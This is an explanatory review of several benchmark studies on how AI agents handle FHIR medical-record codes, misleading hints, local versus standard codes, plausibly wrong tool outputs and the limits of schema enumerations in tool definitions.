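An agent can appear to perform worse even when it is given a correct explanation of a code. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on synthetic patient records in FHIR. An agent checks a claim, such as that a patient received a certain vaccine at their most recent completed visit. It answers that the records support the claim, refute it, conflict, or provide insufficient evidence, and it cites the records it relied on.

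In FHIR R4, the version in the study, a completed visit has the status "finished". "Completed" is a permitted status for a vaccination but not for a visit. The researchers, all at Oracle Health AI, ran 3,600 tasks twice with GPT-5.6 Luna, once with ordinary wording and once with a hint that FHIR records completed visits as "finished".

The main measure, strict success, requires the right answer, exactly the right citations and, where the task needs one, a complete search. The hint raised strict success from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on the 900 tasks where the correct answer for the main claim was "insufficient evidence", the share of correct answers fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

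The paper's counts for these 900 tasks explain why:

| | Ordinary wording | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the visit | 661 | 900 |
| Of these, answered correctly | 208 (31%) | 264 (29%) |
| Agent did not find the visit | 239 | 0 |
| Of these, answered correctly | 235 (98%) | None to count |
| All correct answers | 443 (49%) | 264 (29%) |

An agent that cannot find the visit has no records to examine, so it usually answers "insufficient evidence", which happens to be right in these tasks. With the hint, the agent always found the visit and had to interpret its records, which it did badly in both versions. The hint removed 235 accidental successes and hardly changed the agent's judgment. Strict success rose even on these 900 tasks, from 18.6% to 24.6%, because the agent cited the right records more often.

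The agent's answer changed from right to wrong in 226 of the tasks, and in 169 of those it now said that the records supported the claim. The chart in such a task may contain a relevant record that does not settle the question, such as a laboratory test marked "final" that has no result. Knowing the code for a completed visit does not help the agent interpret the status of a test.

A fuller explanation helped in a separate test, in which the team edited the records of 74 real patients and gave the agents every rule for interpreting the relevant status codes. Correct answers on the insufficient-evidence tasks rose from 1 of 148 to all 148 for Luna, and from none to all 148 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The benchmark used the same rules for scoring, so the result shows that the models could follow them, but not that every hospital would interpret the codes that way.

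An incomplete explanation could increase errors. One note explained which status codes make a laboratory result usable but omitted that the record also needs a value. On 32 tasks with insufficient evidence, Luna wrongly reported the claim as supported 15 times with this note and 3 times with an irrelevant note of the same length.

The effect of the original hint also depended on the model. Terra's strict success rose from 35.9% to 80.4% in a replication, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B showed no clear change. Qwen already found the visit in more than 99% of its runs without the hint, so the hint could help it almost not at all.

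### A correct code that finds nothing

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real patients, using de-identified records converted to FHIR. One question asked when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. An agent searched for LOINC code 9279-1, the correct standard code for respiratory rate, and found nothing because the records use the hospital's own item number, 220210. The agent reported that no such measurement existed, although the records contain a rate of 21 at 2 a.m.

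The agent's mistake was about the database, not medicine. The records come from the Boston hospital whose changing item numbers had disrupted prediction models in the 2019 study. Converting the records to FHIR standardized their structure but left the measurement under its local number, so an agent that expected standard codes throughout could not find it.

An agent can also search the wrong type of record. One agent was asked how many times a patient had output from an ostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen. It searched the procedure records and answered zero, but the hospital had recorded the output 68 times as observations.

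About 24% of the benchmark's questions correctly have an empty answer, so treating every empty result as an error would not solve this problem. An agent can instead fetch all records of a given type and filter them afterwards, without having to guess a code first. With the model o4-mini, this raised the share of relevant records found from 43% to 58%, but the agent did not answer more questions correctly until it could also write programs to sort through the results.

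The best agent in the study answered 50% of the questions correctly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each could read only a small part of a typical patient's record at once, so the score is weak evidence of how well the strongest agents of late 2026 would do. A stronger agent would still face the mismatch between codes, but it might look at a few records first and notice which codes they use.

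### When the tool returns a wrong value

A service can also return a wrong value to the agent, as when the veterans' medication database returned the wrong drug identifiers. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to such errors in online shopping tasks. They replaced one correct value in a tool's input or output with a plausible wrong one, such as "blockchain" instead of "local sports" as a viewer's main interest, and let the agent continue. They repeated each of the 167 cases with the correct value and with a visible failure.

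| Condition | Tasks solved, range across ten models |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 72% to 83% |
| Visible failure | 51% to 56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 28% to 40% |

Every model did better after a visible failure than after a plausible wrong value. The models noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of cases. Agents that noticed it and then called the original tool again solved 66% of the tasks, compared with 39% for those that noticed it but did not repeat the call.

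Agents performed worst when the wrong value was a broader or narrower category than the correct one. They noticed the error about 10% of the time and solved 14% of the tasks. Crosswalks often introduce this kind of error, but only 17 of the 167 cases were of this type, and none involved medical codes.

The errors in *RITE* were also easier to repair than many real ones, because the researchers designed the test so that repeating the original call returned the correct value. The veterans' database itself was wrong, so an agent that repeated its call would have received the same wrong identifier. A bad crosswalk entry also gives the same wrong result each time, so the agent would need another source, such as the original code.

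### What an enumeration can and cannot stop

Li and colleagues conclude that the remedy for silent failure is "one line of schema rather than a better model". Their results support this for values that a service does not recognize. But an enumeration only checks whether a value is on the list, so it cannot catch a listed value that has the wrong meaning.

| Value | What the user or rule needs | Would an enumeration block it? |
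|---|---|---|
| "vice_president" | "vp" | Yes |
| "BOND-1" | S4, the bonding station | Yes |
| "completed", for a visit | "finished" | Yes |
| "used" | Certified pre-owned cars | No, because "used" is also permitted |
| S4, at a drug factory | The bonding station at an aircraft factory | No, because both factories have an S4 |
| LOINC code 9279-1 | Local item 220210 | Only if the list is limited to codes in the records |

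An enumeration can help a model avoid a wrong value even when it allows that value. The models stopped choosing "used" once they could see "cpo" on the list. This works only if the list contains the right value and the model recognizes it. "cpo" is easy to recognize, but S4 is harder. In Chethan's simulations, S4 is a bonding station in the aircraft factory and a tablet press in the drug factory. An agent that applied the first factory's meaning to the second would pass every check and report on the wrong machine.

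Some searches may still have returned wrong results after the 88 silent failures fell to zero. One task was to find engineers, but none of the department values that Li and colleagues discovered means engineering. Unless they missed one, a model with the list had to choose another value, such as "it" or "product", and the search would return people who might not be engineers. The study would not have counted this as a silent failure. A list without a suitable value can therefore replace an empty result, which a careful user might question, with a plausible wrong one.

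A small experiment suggests the same kind of shift. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same rules for its tools either in prose or in a checkable form. With the checkable form, invalid calls fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.7 per run, but valid calls that did not help with the task rose from 0.9 to 3.0, so the total hardly changed. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only one tiny model, which solved none of the tasks in either version.

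*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that must choose a tool or decide that they need none. Restricting answers to a list helped by making unreadable answers readable, but it did not make the models better at judging which answer was right.

Medical vocabularies contain many codes that are valid but unsuitable for a given patient. In an example from *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026), a model recorded type 2 diabetes with nerve damage under the general SNOMED CT code for diabetes. A validator would accept that code, but a rule for type 2 diabetes would miss the patient. The same model wrote "snomed" where FHIR requires the vocabulary's full URI, an error a validator can catch.

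Long code lists are also a practical difficulty. Six stations fit easily into a tool's description, but Gorshkov (2026), in *Transfer Learning for FHIR Questionnaire Terminology Binding*, counted 97,314 active LOINC codes. An agent has to search a vocabulary of that size, and it may then pick a real code with the wrong meaning, as the coding studies found. A hospital could limit the list to codes that occur in its own records. For respiratory rate, the agent would then see 220210 and not 9279-1.

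Somebody also has to keep the list of allowed values current. If a service renames a value and nobody updates the list, the validator will reject the new value and approve the old one, even though a query using it may now return nothing. Pinning the list's version does not prevent this unless the service stays on the same version.

Developers may overlook these problems if they test agents only on simulated services. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for testing agents' tool calls, instructs its checker to treat example values as a category and accept anything similar. For instance, if the documentation mentions "full-time" and "part-time", the checker should also accept "internship". One real job-search service that Li and colleagues tested returns nothing for "internship", so an agent that sends this value could pass in the simulator but fail silently with the real service.

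A service can make a permitted but wrong value easier to detect by returning the value's meaning with the results. Chethan's system does this by attaching station details to each response. If an agent queried bonding data and received data labeled "tablet compression", the mismatch would be a reason to stop, but the experiment did not test whether the model would detect it.
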